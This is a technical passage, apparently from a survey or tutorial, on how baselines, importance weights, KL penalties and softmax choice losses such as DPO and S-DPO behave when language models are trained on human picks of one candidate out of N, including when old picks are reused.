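With ordinary rewards, the expected reward for a prompt is unknown, so many methods estimate it from a group of outputs. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training reasoning models, subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues applied to training on human preferences, instead subtracts the mean of the other N−1 rewards.

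If the rewards are independent, leave-one-out gives an unbiased gradient estimate, because the other outputs' rewards carry no information about this one. The group mean includes the output's own reward, which multiplies the expected update by (N−1)/N. Han and Hu note that developers can absorb this factor into the step size. Under their variance formula, when the reward is unrelated to the score, leave-one-out has N/(N−1) times the variance of a baseline set to the true mean, because it has to estimate that mean.

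Choice labels reverse the roles of the two baselines. The labels in a group always average exactly 1/N, which is the true mean, so the group-mean baseline is a constant that adds no bias and has no estimation error. The leave-one-out baseline depends on the candidate's own label. It is 0 for the chosen candidate, because all the other labels are 0, and 1/(N−1) for a rejected candidate, because one of the other N−1 labels is 1. The resulting weights, 1 and −1/(N−1), are N/(N−1) times the group-mean weights, so the expected update is too large by the same factor, which is 2 for pairs and 4/3 for groups of four.

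GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For choice labels, that standard deviation is √(N−1)/N, so the chosen candidate gets a weight of √(N−1) and each rejected one gets −1/√(N−1).

| Method | Chosen | Each rejected | Weights for N = 4 | Weights for N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 1 − 1/N | −1/N | 0.75, −0.25 | 0.94, −0.06 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | −1/(N−1) | 1, −0.33 | 1, −0.07 |
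| Group mean and division by standard deviation | √(N−1) | −1/√(N−1) | 1.73, −0.58 | 3.87, −0.26 |

In every row, the chosen candidate has N−1 times the weight of a rejected one, with the opposite sign. The methods therefore have the same ratio of noise to signal and differ only in step size. Dividing ordinary rewards by their standard deviation changes the relative influence of different prompts, because rewards vary more in some groups than in others. This doesn't happen with choice labels if all groups are the same size, because they then all have the same standard deviation.

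The step size can still matter. In a dataset that mixes pairs with groups of sixteen, leave-one-out doubles the influence of the pairs and hardly changes that of the larger groups. Dividing by the standard deviation also doubles the influence of the pairs, but multiplies that of the larger groups by about 4.1. The choice of method also changes the balance between the picks and a KL penalty with a fixed β, so developers need to adjust β or the step size to compare methods fairly.

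Human choices also differ from ordinary rewards when all the candidates are equally good. If a program gives every answer in a group the same reward, all the weights are zero and the model doesn't change. Xu and Ding criticize GRPO for wasting computation on such groups. When a person must pick one of four equally good answers, the chosen answer still gets a weight of 0.75 and the others get −0.25, so the update is pure noise, which no constant baseline can remove.

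In the version of GRPO that Hao and colleagues describe, the loss also divides each candidate's term by its number of tokens, which changes more than the step size. With choice labels, and ignoring the other parts of GRPO, this replaces the reward p(y) − b with (p(y) − b)/length. The baseline term is now b/length, which varies between candidates, so it no longer cancels. When p(y) is below b, the reward is negative and a longer output brings it closer to zero, so training favors long bad answers over equally bad short ones.

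### Learned baselines

Another way to reduce noise is to train a value function, a model that predicts the expected reward. With ordinary rewards this can help a lot, because some prompts are much harder than others. Xu and Ding keep a running estimate of the success rate for each prompt, and discount old results faster when the policy has changed a lot. *BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates each prompt's expected reward from the results on other prompts in the batch. On mathematics problems, its squared error was 69% lower than that of an existing method that subtracts the batch average.

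With one-of-N choices, a prompt-level value function has nothing to learn, because the expected label is 1/N for every prompt, easy or hard. The developer already knows this number, and any error in a learned estimate of it would add noise.

A value function can help if its input includes more than the prompt. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for avoiding bias, which is that the baseline for a token uses only information that is independent of that token, given the text before it. For choice data, the baseline could therefore use the other N−1 candidates to predict how easily a new sample would beat them. It could also use the prompt and the candidate's earlier tokens, in which case the prediction could fall below 1/N after a bad opening sentence. The paper also allows the baseline to use the other outputs' rewards, but it assumes that the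 outputs are independent. This doesn't extend to choice labels, because the other candidates' labels reveal whether this one won.

A prediction that uses the whole candidate is a different matter. Suppose a developer trains a model p̂(y) to predict each candidate's choice probability and subtracts it from the label. The expected contribution of a candidate becomes

E[(c − p̂(y)) s(y)] = E[(p(y) − p̂(y)) s(y)],

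so the generator learns only from the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor is perfect, the expected gradient is zero and training stops making progress, even though the generator still produces bad outputs.

An imperfect predictor can make training move a logit in the wrong direction. In the three-output example, suppose the predictor is right about B and C but gives A a choice probability of 0.5 instead of 0.860. The expected gradient is then +0.130 for A's logit, −0.086 for B's and −0.043 for C's. Training therefore lowers B's logit, although the correct gradient would raise it, and lowers it more than the logit of C, the worst output.

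Adding back the average of the subtracted term removes the bias. Greensmith and colleagues treat baselines as a case of control variates, a standard technique that subtracts a quantity with a known average and then adds that average back. For a constant baseline the average is zero, so there is nothing to add. For p̂(y) it is E[p̂(y) s(y)], which a developer can estimate by sampling more outputs from the current model and scoring them with the predictor, without more human judgments. If the predictor is accurate, this can considerably reduce the noise from the human picks, but it requires training a separate model and generating extra samples, which the direct route was meant to avoid.

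## Why the baseline matters when old choices are reused

Human picks are expensive, so developers usually reuse them. They train on the same records several times, or train a new model on picks people made among an older model's outputs. After the first update, the candidates no longer come from the current version of the model being trained. The baseline then affects what the model learns, as well as the noise in its updates.

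### What a baseline does on old samples

Let μ be the distribution that the candidates came from. The average score over the data is

E_μ[s] = Σ μ(y) ∇ log π(y) = −∇ KL(μ‖π).

The average score is zero while π equals μ, but generally not once they differ. A step along it moves the model closer to the data. The estimator subtracts b times each score, so a positive baseline moves the model away from the data and a negative one moves it closer.

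In the two-output model from earlier, suppose the old version produced A 80% of the time and the current version produces it 90% of the time. A's score is now 0.1 and B's is −0.9, so the average score over old samples is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.1. A constant reward of 1 would therefore lower θ, moving the model back towards its old version. Subtracting a baseline of 1 pushes θ up instead, away from the old version, and this push grows as the model moves further away.

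Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, derive this effect for rewards of any sign. For choice labels, their result says that the expected loss for a group is, up to a constant,

KL(q‖π) − N·b·KL(μ‖π),

where q is again the distribution of chosen outputs. The first term rewards imitating the winners, and the second rewards being unlike the candidates as a whole.

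### The optimum on a fixed dataset

Output y appears N·μ(y) times per group on average, and each appearance has an average weight of p(y) − b. The expected loss is therefore

L = −Σ N·μ(y)·(p(y) − b)·log π(y).

Here p(y) is the chance of beating other samples from μ, so it stays the same as π changes. If b is below the smallest p(y), every output has a positive weight, and a sufficiently flexible model minimizes the loss by making its probabilities proportional to the weights. The weights sum to 1 − N·b, so the minimum is

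π*(y) = μ(y)·(p(y) − b) / (1/N − b).

If b is above p(y) for some output, that output has a negative weight, and the loss falls without limit as the model's probability of producing it goes to zero. The average of p(y) over the data is 1/N, so some output must have p(y) below 1/N unless all outputs are equally likely to win. Setting b = 1/N, the low-variance choice on fresh data, therefore gives a loss with no minimum on reused data whenever some outputs are more likely to win than others.

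The table applies this to the three-output example, where the old model produced A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and a person always picked the best of four samples.

| Baseline | Weights on log π for A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 0.344, 0.648, 0.008 | 0.344, 0.648, 0.008 |
| b = 0.005 | 0.342, 0.636, 0.002 | 0.349, 0.649, 0.002 |
| b = 0.25 | 0.244, 0.048, −0.292 | No minimum |

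The baseline of 0.005 is safe here only because it is below C's choice probability of 0.007. In real datasets, even a baseline this small is rarely safe, because long texts hardly ever repeat. A rejected text usually appears once, with a label of 0, and any positive baseline then leaves the loss without a minimum.

The reused data still contain C in the old proportion, so with b = 0.25 and one logit per output, every step changes the logits by the weights in the last row, however rarely the model now produces C. On fresh data, C would stop appearing among the candidates, and training would stop changing its logit.

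In this example the runaway happens to end well, because A's logit rises fastest and the model ends up always producing A. It ends badly if A starts out rarer. Suppose the old model produced A, B and C with probabilities 0.01, 0.6 and 0.39. The logits then change by +0.029, +0.337 and −0.367 per step, and the model ends up always producing B. With fresh picks, A would start to gain on B once C had nearly disappeared, because people always pick A over B. With old picks, B keeps gaining from its old wins over C. In a real network the outputs also share parameters, so pushing one output endlessly shifts probability among the others, including ones that were never sampled.

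Marek and Ryabinin compared reward schemes on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. When they trained a small Qwen3 model on a fixed set of answers, training was stable only with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure. It was unstable with rewards of 0 and −1, or when they subtracted the group mean. Le Roux and colleagues likewise found that plain REINFORCE considerably reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems as the training data became more out of date.

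Marek and Ryabinin found the opposite ranking when they generated new answers at every step from a slightly perturbed copy of the model. Rewards of 1 and 0 were the least stable, and group-centered rewards were the most stable. Positive rewards pull the model towards the sampler, which is harmless if the sampler is fixed. In this experiment, they replaced the sampler after each step with a newly perturbed copy of the model, so the errors accumulated. A baseline of zero is therefore safe for a fixed dataset of picks, but a poor choice for continuous training when the sampler differs slightly from the model.

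The drawback of b = 0 on a fixed dataset is that the model only learns to imitate the winners. In the example, it stops at 34% A, and going further requires new picks. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) studies baselines between the two extremes. With b = 0.1 in the example, C's logit falls forever, but the probabilities of A and B settle at 41% and 59%. Above b = 0.217, all the probability goes to A. The probabilities can therefore converge even if the loss does not, at least in a model where lowering C's logit has no side effects.

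### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the model has moved far from the data. If the candidates came from the starting model, the first update has the correct expected direction, and the next few are nearly correct.

The loss keeps falling throughout, so a developer needs a separate test, such as new human comparisons, to decide when to stop. In the original A/B/C example with b = 0.25 and a step size of 1, the model's probabilities for A, B and C are 29%, 65% and 6% after five steps, and 54%, 45% and 1% after ten. Early stopping also limits how much the model can learn from picks the developer has already paid for.

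### Importance weights

Importance weighting multiplies each candidate's term by π(y)/μ(y), so an output that the current model produces twice as often as the old one counts twice. This turns an average over old samples into an average over current ones:

N·E_μ[(π/μ)(c − b)s] = N·E_π[(p(y) − b)s] = N·E_π[p(y)s].

The baseline cancels again. The objective is now the chance that a new sample beats N−1 samples from the old model, and it is highest if the model always produces A, the output with the highest p(y). Replacing those N−1 samples with ones from the current model would require multiplying the ratios of all N candidates, which adds much more noise.

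Even one candidate's weight can be very noisy, because it is a product of one ratio per token. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, roughly a 10% difference in probability. The average squared weight is then about exp(0.01·T) for T tokens, and the number of picks needed for a given precision grows by about the same factor. That factor is about 1.3 for 24 tokens and 22,000 for 1,000 tokens. Importance weighting also requires the old model's probability for each candidate, which developers often don't have if the text came from a person or another company's model.

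Researchers who trained models on logs from search engines and advertising systems encountered the baseline problem earlier. A log records what the system showed, how likely it was to show it and how the user responded, but nothing about the alternatives. Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018), in *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, point out that even with exact importance weights, adding a constant to every loss can completely change which model scores best on a finite log. A flexible model can score well by giving almost no probability to anything in the log if all the losses are positive, or by copying the log if they are all negative, and in both cases it learns where the old system happened to sample.

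BanditNet uses the fact that importance weights should average 1. It divides the estimated loss by the observed average weight, so adding a constant to every loss only adds that constant to the estimate. This ratio is hard to optimize in small batches, so BanditNet instead subtracts a constant λ from each loss, trains a model for each of several values of λ, and keeps the model with the lowest normalized estimate.

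The BanditNet paper tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. It used a simulated log in which a system guessed one label per image and got 49% wrong. The new model was told only whether each guess was right. Its error rate fell from 13% to 8.2% as the log grew. Values of λ between 0.8 and 1 worked well. If a right guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the baseline b equals 1 − λ, so these values correspond to baselines between 0 and 0.2, and the model learns mostly from right guesses. With λ = 0, or b = 1, the model learned only by making wrong guesses less likely, and it did worse than the system that had produced the log. The usual baseline, the learned model's expected reward, was about 0.9 here, which is also far outside the range that worked.

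### Truncated and clipped weights

Developers usually control the noise by capping large importance weights or ignoring candidates with extreme weights. Han and Hu show that these changes make the expected update depend again on constants added to the reward.

For example, suppose the A/B/C model has reached the b = 0 optimum while the data still come from the old model. The exact weights are 3.44 for A, 1.08 for B and 0.03 for C. If a developer caps them at 2, they no longer fully correct for how rarely the old model produced A. A reward of 1 for every output should leave the logits unchanged on average, but with the capped weights it lowers A's logit by an average of 0.094 per sample and raises B's by 0.093.

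Han and Hu repair this by estimating the covariance between the reward and the weighted score. If f is the capped weight, the covariance is

E_μ[r·f·s] − E_μ[r]·E_μ[f·s].

Adding a constant to r changes both terms equally, so their difference stays the same. For choice labels the average reward is exactly 1/N, so subtracting b = 1/N from each label gives the covariance without having to estimate the average. This works if each candidate has one weight for its whole text. If each token has its own weight, as in PPO, subtracting the group mean leaves a bias, because the average weighted score differs between texts. Han and Hu recommend adding Marek and Ryabinin's score centering, which subtracts the average score over the vocabulary at each position. This requires the old model's probabilities for at least the most likely tokens, and Marek and Ryabinin found that storing the top 128 was enough.

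Invariance to constants does not guarantee a minimum, though. If every weight is 1, the covariance is the b = 1/N update, which diverged in the example. For a minimum to exist, the weight on a rejected output must also shrink towards zero as the output becomes rare. Capping large weights allows this, but clipping weights to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 prevents it. PPO's form of clipping instead stops lowering a rejected token's probability once it has fallen by a set fraction, typically about 20%. This bounds the update but limits what the model can learn from each batch.

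Le Roux and colleagues give outputs with a positive reward their full weight and multiply the weight of those with a negative reward by π/μ, capped at 1. On the A/B/C data with b = 1/4, the push towards the chosen candidate stays constant, while the push away from rejected ones fades as they become less likely. The model settles at 57% A, 42% B and 0.4% C, compared with 34% A when it imitates the winners. In their mathematics experiments, the rule outperformed plain REINFORCE, PPO and DPO on old data. The baseline still matters because it determines which outputs count as negative and how strongly the rule pushes the model away from them.

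The lack of clipping may also explain part of the gap between training on old and fresh preference data. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) found in *Humanline* that Llama3-8B-Instruct's win rates were 1.3 to 1.6 times as high after training on fresh samples as after training on old ones. They closed the gap by clipping each token's probability ratio and regularly replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained. They attribute the improvement to a resemblance between clipping and the way people misjudge probabilities. A simpler explanation is that clipping stops old samples from pushing the model indefinitely. The method closed the gap only if the old texts were already fairly likely under the reference model.

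### A KL penalty and the baseline it needs

A KL penalty replaces the label c with c − β log(π/π_ref). As a rejected output becomes rarer, the penalty raises its adjusted reward, until updates start to increase the output's probability instead of lowering it. The model therefore settles with any constant baseline, but the baseline affects where.

Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, showed that one baseline leads to the optimum of the penalized objective without importance weights. For each prompt, this baseline is the average adjusted reward over the data, recomputed as the model changes. At the optimum, π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), every output has the same adjusted reward, so subtracting the average leaves zero. The update then vanishes whatever distribution the samples came from, provided they cover all the outputs that the reference model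 can produce.

In practice, the method compares two outputs and trains the model until the difference between their log-ratios equals the difference between their rewards divided by β. If the preferred and rejected outputs have fixed rewards, this becomes Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), one of the self-limiting losses.

Flet-Berliac and colleagues tested the idea on a model with three possible outputs, which had rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1, using data that consisted mostly of the worst output. Because all the rewards were positive, the model trained without a baseline learned to imitate the data and ended up worse than it started. Using the current model's expected reward as the baseline helped, but the model still settled on the wrong probabilities. With their own baseline, the model reached the optimum.

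For one-of-N choices with the old model as the reference, the required baseline is 1/N + β·KL(μ‖π). It starts at 1/N and rises as the model moves away from the old one. In the A/B/C example with β = 0.5 and p(y) as the reward, the baseline rises to 0.319, and the trained model produces A, B and C 30%, 54% and 16% of the time. If a developer keeps the baseline at its starting value of 0.25, the model produces them 26%, 57% and 17% of the time, so the error is small here.

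A larger problem with the penalty is that C keeps 16% of the probability although it almost never wins. With β = 0.1 the model produces A 98% of the time, but a low β also makes each pick affect the model more. A single pick gives the chosen text a label 1 higher than a rejected text's, so a model that fits the data fully multiplies the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model by e^10, or about 22,000, in favor of the chosen text.

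Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, study updates that multiply the score by a weight and by the reward minus a baseline that depends only on the prompt. They prove that such an update can stop at the best policy only if it uses importance weights for whole texts or combines a KL penalty with this baseline. Their guarantee for the second method requires data that cover the outputs of every policy that training might consider. Without that coverage, the model may come to favor texts whose quality the data provide little evidence about.

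The paper also shows that lowering the baseline by a constant δ adds δ times the ordinary imitation loss on all the candidates, including the rejected ones. This keeps the model near outputs people have judged, and the data then need to cover only the policy the developer hopes to match. The best policy is no longer exactly a stopping point for training, but the δ in the proof shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so the distortion disappears as the dataset grows.

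## Losses that model the human's choice as a softmax

Prediction losses assume a formula for how people choose and adjust the model to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, whereas policy-gradient losses treat each pick as a reward. Both make the same first update, but a prediction loss makes smaller updates once the model predicts the picks well.

### From a choice model to a loss

The usual formula is Luce's rule, which gives candidate k the probability

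P(k) = exp(r_k) / Σ_j exp(r_j).

The right-hand side is the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) connects it to the multinomial logit model from economics. In that model, each candidate's appeal is its reward plus a random disturbance, and the person chooses the candidate with the greatest appeal. If the disturbances are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities satisfy Luce's rule exactly.

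The softmax choice loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed pick:

L = −log P(k) = −r_k + log Σ_j exp(r_j).

If all four candidates have equal rewards, the loss is log 4, or 1.39. If the chosen candidate's reward is 2 higher than each of the others, its softmax probability is 71% and the loss falls to 0.34.

Ziegler and colleagues trained their 2019 reward model with this loss on human choices among four candidates. Their printed formula lacks the minus sign, and minimizing it as printed would push the chosen candidate's reward below the others. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the loss unchanged, so the choices cannot determine the average reward. Ziegler and colleagues therefore normalized the rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1.

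### Using the generator as its own reward model

Solving the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), for the reward gives

r(y) = β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all possible outputs. Nobody can compute Z for a language model, but it is the same for every candidate that answers a given prompt, so it cancels in Luce's rule. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this substitution to train a generator directly on pairs. Writing h_i for log [π(y_i)/π_ref(y_i)], the same step for N candidates gives

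L = −log [exp(β h_k) / Σ_j exp(β h_j)].

In *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) derived this loss for one winner and several unranked losers, and called it S-DPO. They started from the Plackett–Luce model, in which a person ranks candidates by picking the best, then the best of the rest, and so on. They added up the probabilities of all the rankings that start with the winner. Given the first pick, the probabilities of the possible orders of the remaining candidates sum to 1, so the total is just the probability of picking the winner first under Luce's rule.

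Their data were not quite one-of-N choices, because the chosen candidate was an item that a user of a recommender system later chose, while the rejected ones were randomly drawn titles. In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use the same loss to teach models to follow complex instructions. To produce the rejected answers, they delete or reverse some of the instructions before a model responds.

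If people follow Luce's rule and the picks cover every output, a sufficiently flexible model minimizes the loss when its probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), whichever model generated the candidates. In the A/B/C example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, imitating the winners of four-way picks gives A 19.9% of the probability. On the same picks, the softmax choice loss with β = 1 gives A 27.7%, which imitation approaches only as the groups become very large. With β = 0.5, the loss gives A 53.6%, B 43.5% and C 2.9%. The loss can therefore move the model further than imitation does without new picks, but how far it moves the model depends on the assumption that people follow Luce's rule.

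*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) leaves the reference model out of the choice formula. Its loss for one winner among N is

L = −(1/α) log [π(y_k)^α / Σ_j π(y_j)^α],

where α controls how varied the trained model's outputs are. Under the same assumptions, it is minimized when each output has a probability proportional to exp(r(y)/α). With α = 1, the model in the example would produce A 66.5% of the time, even though A started at 10%. In an experiment with children's stories, GPT-4o picked the best of four stories for each of about 5,000 groups. The trained model's stories beat those of a model that had only imitated the winners in up to 67.8% of comparisons, or 70.5% when the training gave some groups more weight. S-DPO reached 66.0%.

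### The gradient and the first step

Let p̂_i be the probability that the formula gives to candidate i, so that p̂_i = exp(β h_i) / Σ_j exp(β h_j). The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of h_i is just the score s_i. Differentiating the loss and reversing the sign gives the update direction

β [s_k − Σ_j p̂_j s_j] = β [(1 − p̂_k) s_k − Σ_rejected p̂_i s_i],

or β Σ_i (c_i − p̂_i) s_i. This looks like the policy-gradient estimator, with the constant baseline b replaced by the model's own prediction for each candidate.

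Training normally starts with the model equal to the reference model. Every h_i is then 0 and every p̂_i is 1/N, so the update is

β Σ_i (c_i − 1/N) s_i.

This is exactly β times the policy-gradient step with b = 1/N, regardless of where the candidates came from. This holds even for data like Hong and colleagues', where the push-down terms generally do not cancel.

The link to the policy gradient extends beyond the first step. Up to a constant, the loss for any group is

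L = −β Σ_i (c_i − 1/N) log π(y_i) + KL(uniform ‖ p̂),

where "uniform" gives each candidate probability 1/N. The sum is the policy-gradient loss with b = 1/N. The KL term doesn't depend on which candidate the person picked, and it grows as the predictions become more uneven. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, proved the version for pairs, in which the baseline is 1/2.

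When training reuses data, the KL term reduces the weight of the push against a rejected text as p̂_i falls, while the plain policy gradient keeps that weight constant. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO without these changing weights could make a language model degenerate.

This loss subtracts a prediction computed from the generator's own probabilities, rather than one from a separately trained predictor used as a baseline. If people follow Luce's rule, this prediction becomes accurate for every group only when the generator has learned the right differences between the candidates' rewards.

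If one output always wins, no finite difference in reward fits the picks perfectly. The same is true of a dataset in which each long text appears only once, because the model can always lower the loss by widening the gap between the chosen text and the others. The gap keeps growing, but roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps instead of in proportion to it.

The slowdown may also come late, because a small β leaves the weights close to those of the plain policy gradient until the model has moved far from the reference model. With β = 0.1, a model that assigns 90% probability to the human's choice among four texts must have made the chosen text about 2 × 10^14 times as likely, relative to each rejected text, as it was under the reference model.

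*Soft Preference Optimization* predicts the person's choice from how likely each candidate is under the model, so the candidates do not start with equal weights. For example, if four candidates have log-probabilities of −40, −45, −50 and −60, the initial predictions with α = 0.1 are 47%, 29%, 17% and 6%. The update is therefore larger when the person picks a candidate that the model rarely produces. With α = 1, the first candidate's prediction is already above 99%, and picking it produces almost no update.

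### Splitting one pick into pairs

Developers who have software for pairwise DPO can turn one pick into N−1 pairs, each consisting of the chosen candidate and one rejected candidate. Adding up the pairwise losses gives the update direction

β Σ_rejected σ(β h_j − β h_k) (s_k − s_j),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). At the start every σ is 1/2, and the sum becomes

(β/2) [(N−1) s_k − Σ_rejected s_j] = (N/2) · β Σ_i (c_i − 1/N) s_i.

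This has the same direction again but is N/2 times as long, which is twice as long for four candidates and eight times as long for sixteen. Averaging over the pairs instead of adding them makes the factor N/(2(N−1)), or 2/3 for four candidates. Comparing the two losses at the same learning rate and β therefore also compares different step sizes.

The agreement follows from two properties of these losses. They depend only on differences between the log-ratios h_i, so the weights on the N scores sum to zero. They also give equal weight to rejected candidates with equal log-ratios, so all the rejected candidates have the same weight at the start. These two conditions determine the weights up to a constant factor.

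The differences appear once the log-ratios are unequal. Suppose that, after some training, β h is 0.5 for the chosen candidate and 0, −1 and −2 for the rejected ones. The table gives the weight on each score before multiplying by β, with the pairwise weights divided by N/2 so that the first steps are equal.

| Loss | Chosen (0.5) | Rejected (0) | Rejected (−1) | Rejected (−2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
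| Policy gradient, b = 1/4 | +0.750 | −0.250 | −0.250 | −0.250 |
| Softmax choice loss | +0.477 | −0.317 | −0.117 | −0.043 |
| Three pairs | +0.318 | −0.189 | −0.091 | −0.038 |

The policy gradient keeps pushing equally against all three rejected candidates. The softmax choice loss pushes mostly against the one the model still rates highly, which Chen and colleagues call a hard negative, and nearly ignores the one that has fallen furthest. The pairwise loss also pushes harder against the hard negative, but it compares each rejected candidate only with the chosen one.

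This matters most in large groups. Suppose β h is 2.7 higher for the chosen candidate than for each of the other fifteen in a group of sixteen. The softmax formula gives the chosen candidate a probability of only 50%, because the other fifteen share the rest. Its weight is therefore 0.5, a little over half of its starting value. The pairwise formula gives the chosen candidate a 94% chance of beating each of the others separately, so the pairwise weights have fallen to about an eighth of their starting values.

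Tang and Feng also test a choice model, called Mallows-RMJ, in which the probability of a pick depends only on the candidate's rank in the group, not on the size of the reward differences. After smoothing, its update has the same initial direction. Its weight for each pair is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is largest when β h is equal for the two candidates. If β h is 5 lower for the chosen candidate than for a rejected one, the weight on that pair is 0.007, compared with 0.99 in pairwise DPO. Picks that strongly contradict the model's ranking therefore have little effect on training, which limits the damage from mistaken picks but makes it harder to correct the model when it is wrong.

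### What pair-splitting costs

According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), splitting a ranking into pairs keeps the data but discards their joint structure. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares two ways of learning a reward from a person's ranking of all K outputs. One maximizes the likelihood of the whole ranking. The other splits the ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs, as OpenAI did for its InstructGPT models. The analysis assumes that people follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

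Both methods recover the correct weights as the number of rankings n grows, with error shrinking in proportion to 1/√n. The full likelihood has lower variance in large samples, but Zhu and colleagues' finite-sample bound for it is worse by a factor that grows with K, which they attribute to a loose analysis.

Zhu and colleagues also show that a good average fit may not be enough. In an example with four possible outputs, choosing the one with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the developer collects. Lowering the estimates for poorly covered outputs fixes this, and they see it as a justification for penalties that keep the generator near its starting point.

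The theorem on variance doesn't cover a one-of-N choice, which reveals only the N−1 pairs that include the winner. But splitting the choice into these pairs still leads to the correct rewards if people follow Luce's rule. The pairwise loss assumes that if either A or B won, the probability that it was A is exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)). Under Luce's rule, this is true whatever else was in the group.

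The full likelihood is also at least as efficient for single picks in large samples, but the difference may be small. When the candidates are equally good, the two losses give updates in the same direction, so splitting loses no efficiency. When the rewards are unequal, splitting takes slightly more picks for the same precision, about 5% more for three candidates with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and a reward model with one adjustable weight. Splitting full rankings takes about 6% more rankings for the same precision, even when the four candidates ranked are equally good.

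Tang and Feng found a much larger gap in practice. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on groups of five answers, with a reward model in place of human judges. On AlpacaEval 2, where another model compares answers with GPT-4-Turbo's, training with the softmax choice loss on the single best answer gave a win rate of 48.1%. DPO on all the pairs implied by the top two answers gave 38.5%, despite using more information about the ranking. A loss of a few percent in statistical efficiency can't explain a gap this large. One possible reason is that splitting the ranking into pairs produces seven pairs per prompt, which changes how far training moves the model.

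Under the softmax model, when candidates are equally good, the Fisher information in a pick (a standard measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters) is proportional to 1 − 1/N, which is 0.5 for a pair and 0.75 for a group of four. The three comparisons from a four-way pick therefore carry only as much information as 1.5 independent pairs, because they share a winner. Under these assumptions, one pick never carries more information than two pairs, however large the group. A full ranking of four carries as much as about 3.8 pairs.

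Work on choosing which items to compare finds a similar limit. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) proves that when each query returns only the item picked from a group, finding a nearly best item takes the same order of queries whatever the group size. It also proves that getting a ranking of the group's top m items instead cuts the number of queries by a factor of about m. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) reaches the same conclusion for ranking all the items.

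Rankings from real people may contain less information than the Plackett–Luce model implies. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show that under this model a ranking of K outputs contains K/2 independent comparisons. In theory, a developer could put several copies of A and B in one group and get several independent comparisons of A with B. They doubt that one person would rank the copies independently and warn that the gain may be an artifact of the model. Whether people's picks follow the softmax rule at all is an empirical question.

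### What the loss leaves undetermined

The softmax choice loss depends only on differences between log-ratios. Subtracting 100 from every h_i makes all N candidates e^100 times less likely but leaves every p̂_i and the loss unchanged. Guo and colleagues call this likelihood underdetermination. *C2-DPO* (2025) makes the same point for pairs, where a line of solutions fits the data equally well and the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected output can fall towards zero along that line.

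With a separate reward model, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. In a generator, the reward is tied to a probability, and the probabilities of all outputs must sum to 1. If the comparisons cover every output, as in the A/B/C example, this constraint fixes the overall level of the rewards. If they cover only four of 10^113 possible texts, it hardly constrains the four candidates, because their probabilities can all fall while those of texts that nobody compared rise.

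The loss neither penalizes nor rewards a fall in all the candidates' probabilities. Whether they fall together depends on how updates to the network's shared parameters affect each one. Once the chosen candidate is far enough ahead, the gradient weights are close to zero, so the loss doesn't bring its probability back up.

Guo and colleagues trace the problem to the KL term in their version of the decomposition. If it covered all outputs, it would be zero only when the model equaled the reference model, but DPO computes it only on the pairs that people judged. The term doesn't need human labels, so a developer can extend it to other outputs. Their method, PRO, groups all the unjudged outputs into one "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the judged ones. With the complete term, all unjudged outputs have the same ratio of model probability to reference probability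 at the optimum, if one exists. Outputs that win more than half their comparisons have a higher ratio, and those that win less than half have a lower one.

*Soft Preference Optimization* instead adds an ordinary KL penalty, estimated from texts that the current model generates at intervals. In a test on Llama2-7B, this gave a win rate of 60.8% against the starting model, compared with 54.1% to 59.9% for three penalties computed only on the judged texts. Generating these texts slows training, but it lets the penalty apply to outputs that people never judged.

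## Where probability goes when most sampled outputs are pushed down

When the probabilities of all the candidates fall, the probabilities of some other outputs must rise. Which ones rise depends on the baseline and on how likely each output already was.

### One update with a separate logit for each output

Take a model with one logit z_k for each output k. If a candidate has weight w in the loss, an update with step size α raises its own logit by αw(1 − π), where π is its probability, and lowers every other logit by αwπ_k. The weights c_i − b in a group sum to 1 − N·b, so the logit of an output that does not appear in the group changes by

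Δz_k = −α·π_k·(1 − N·b).

The logit falls by α·π_k when b = 0, does not change when b = 1/N, and rises by α·(N−1)·π_k when b = 1.

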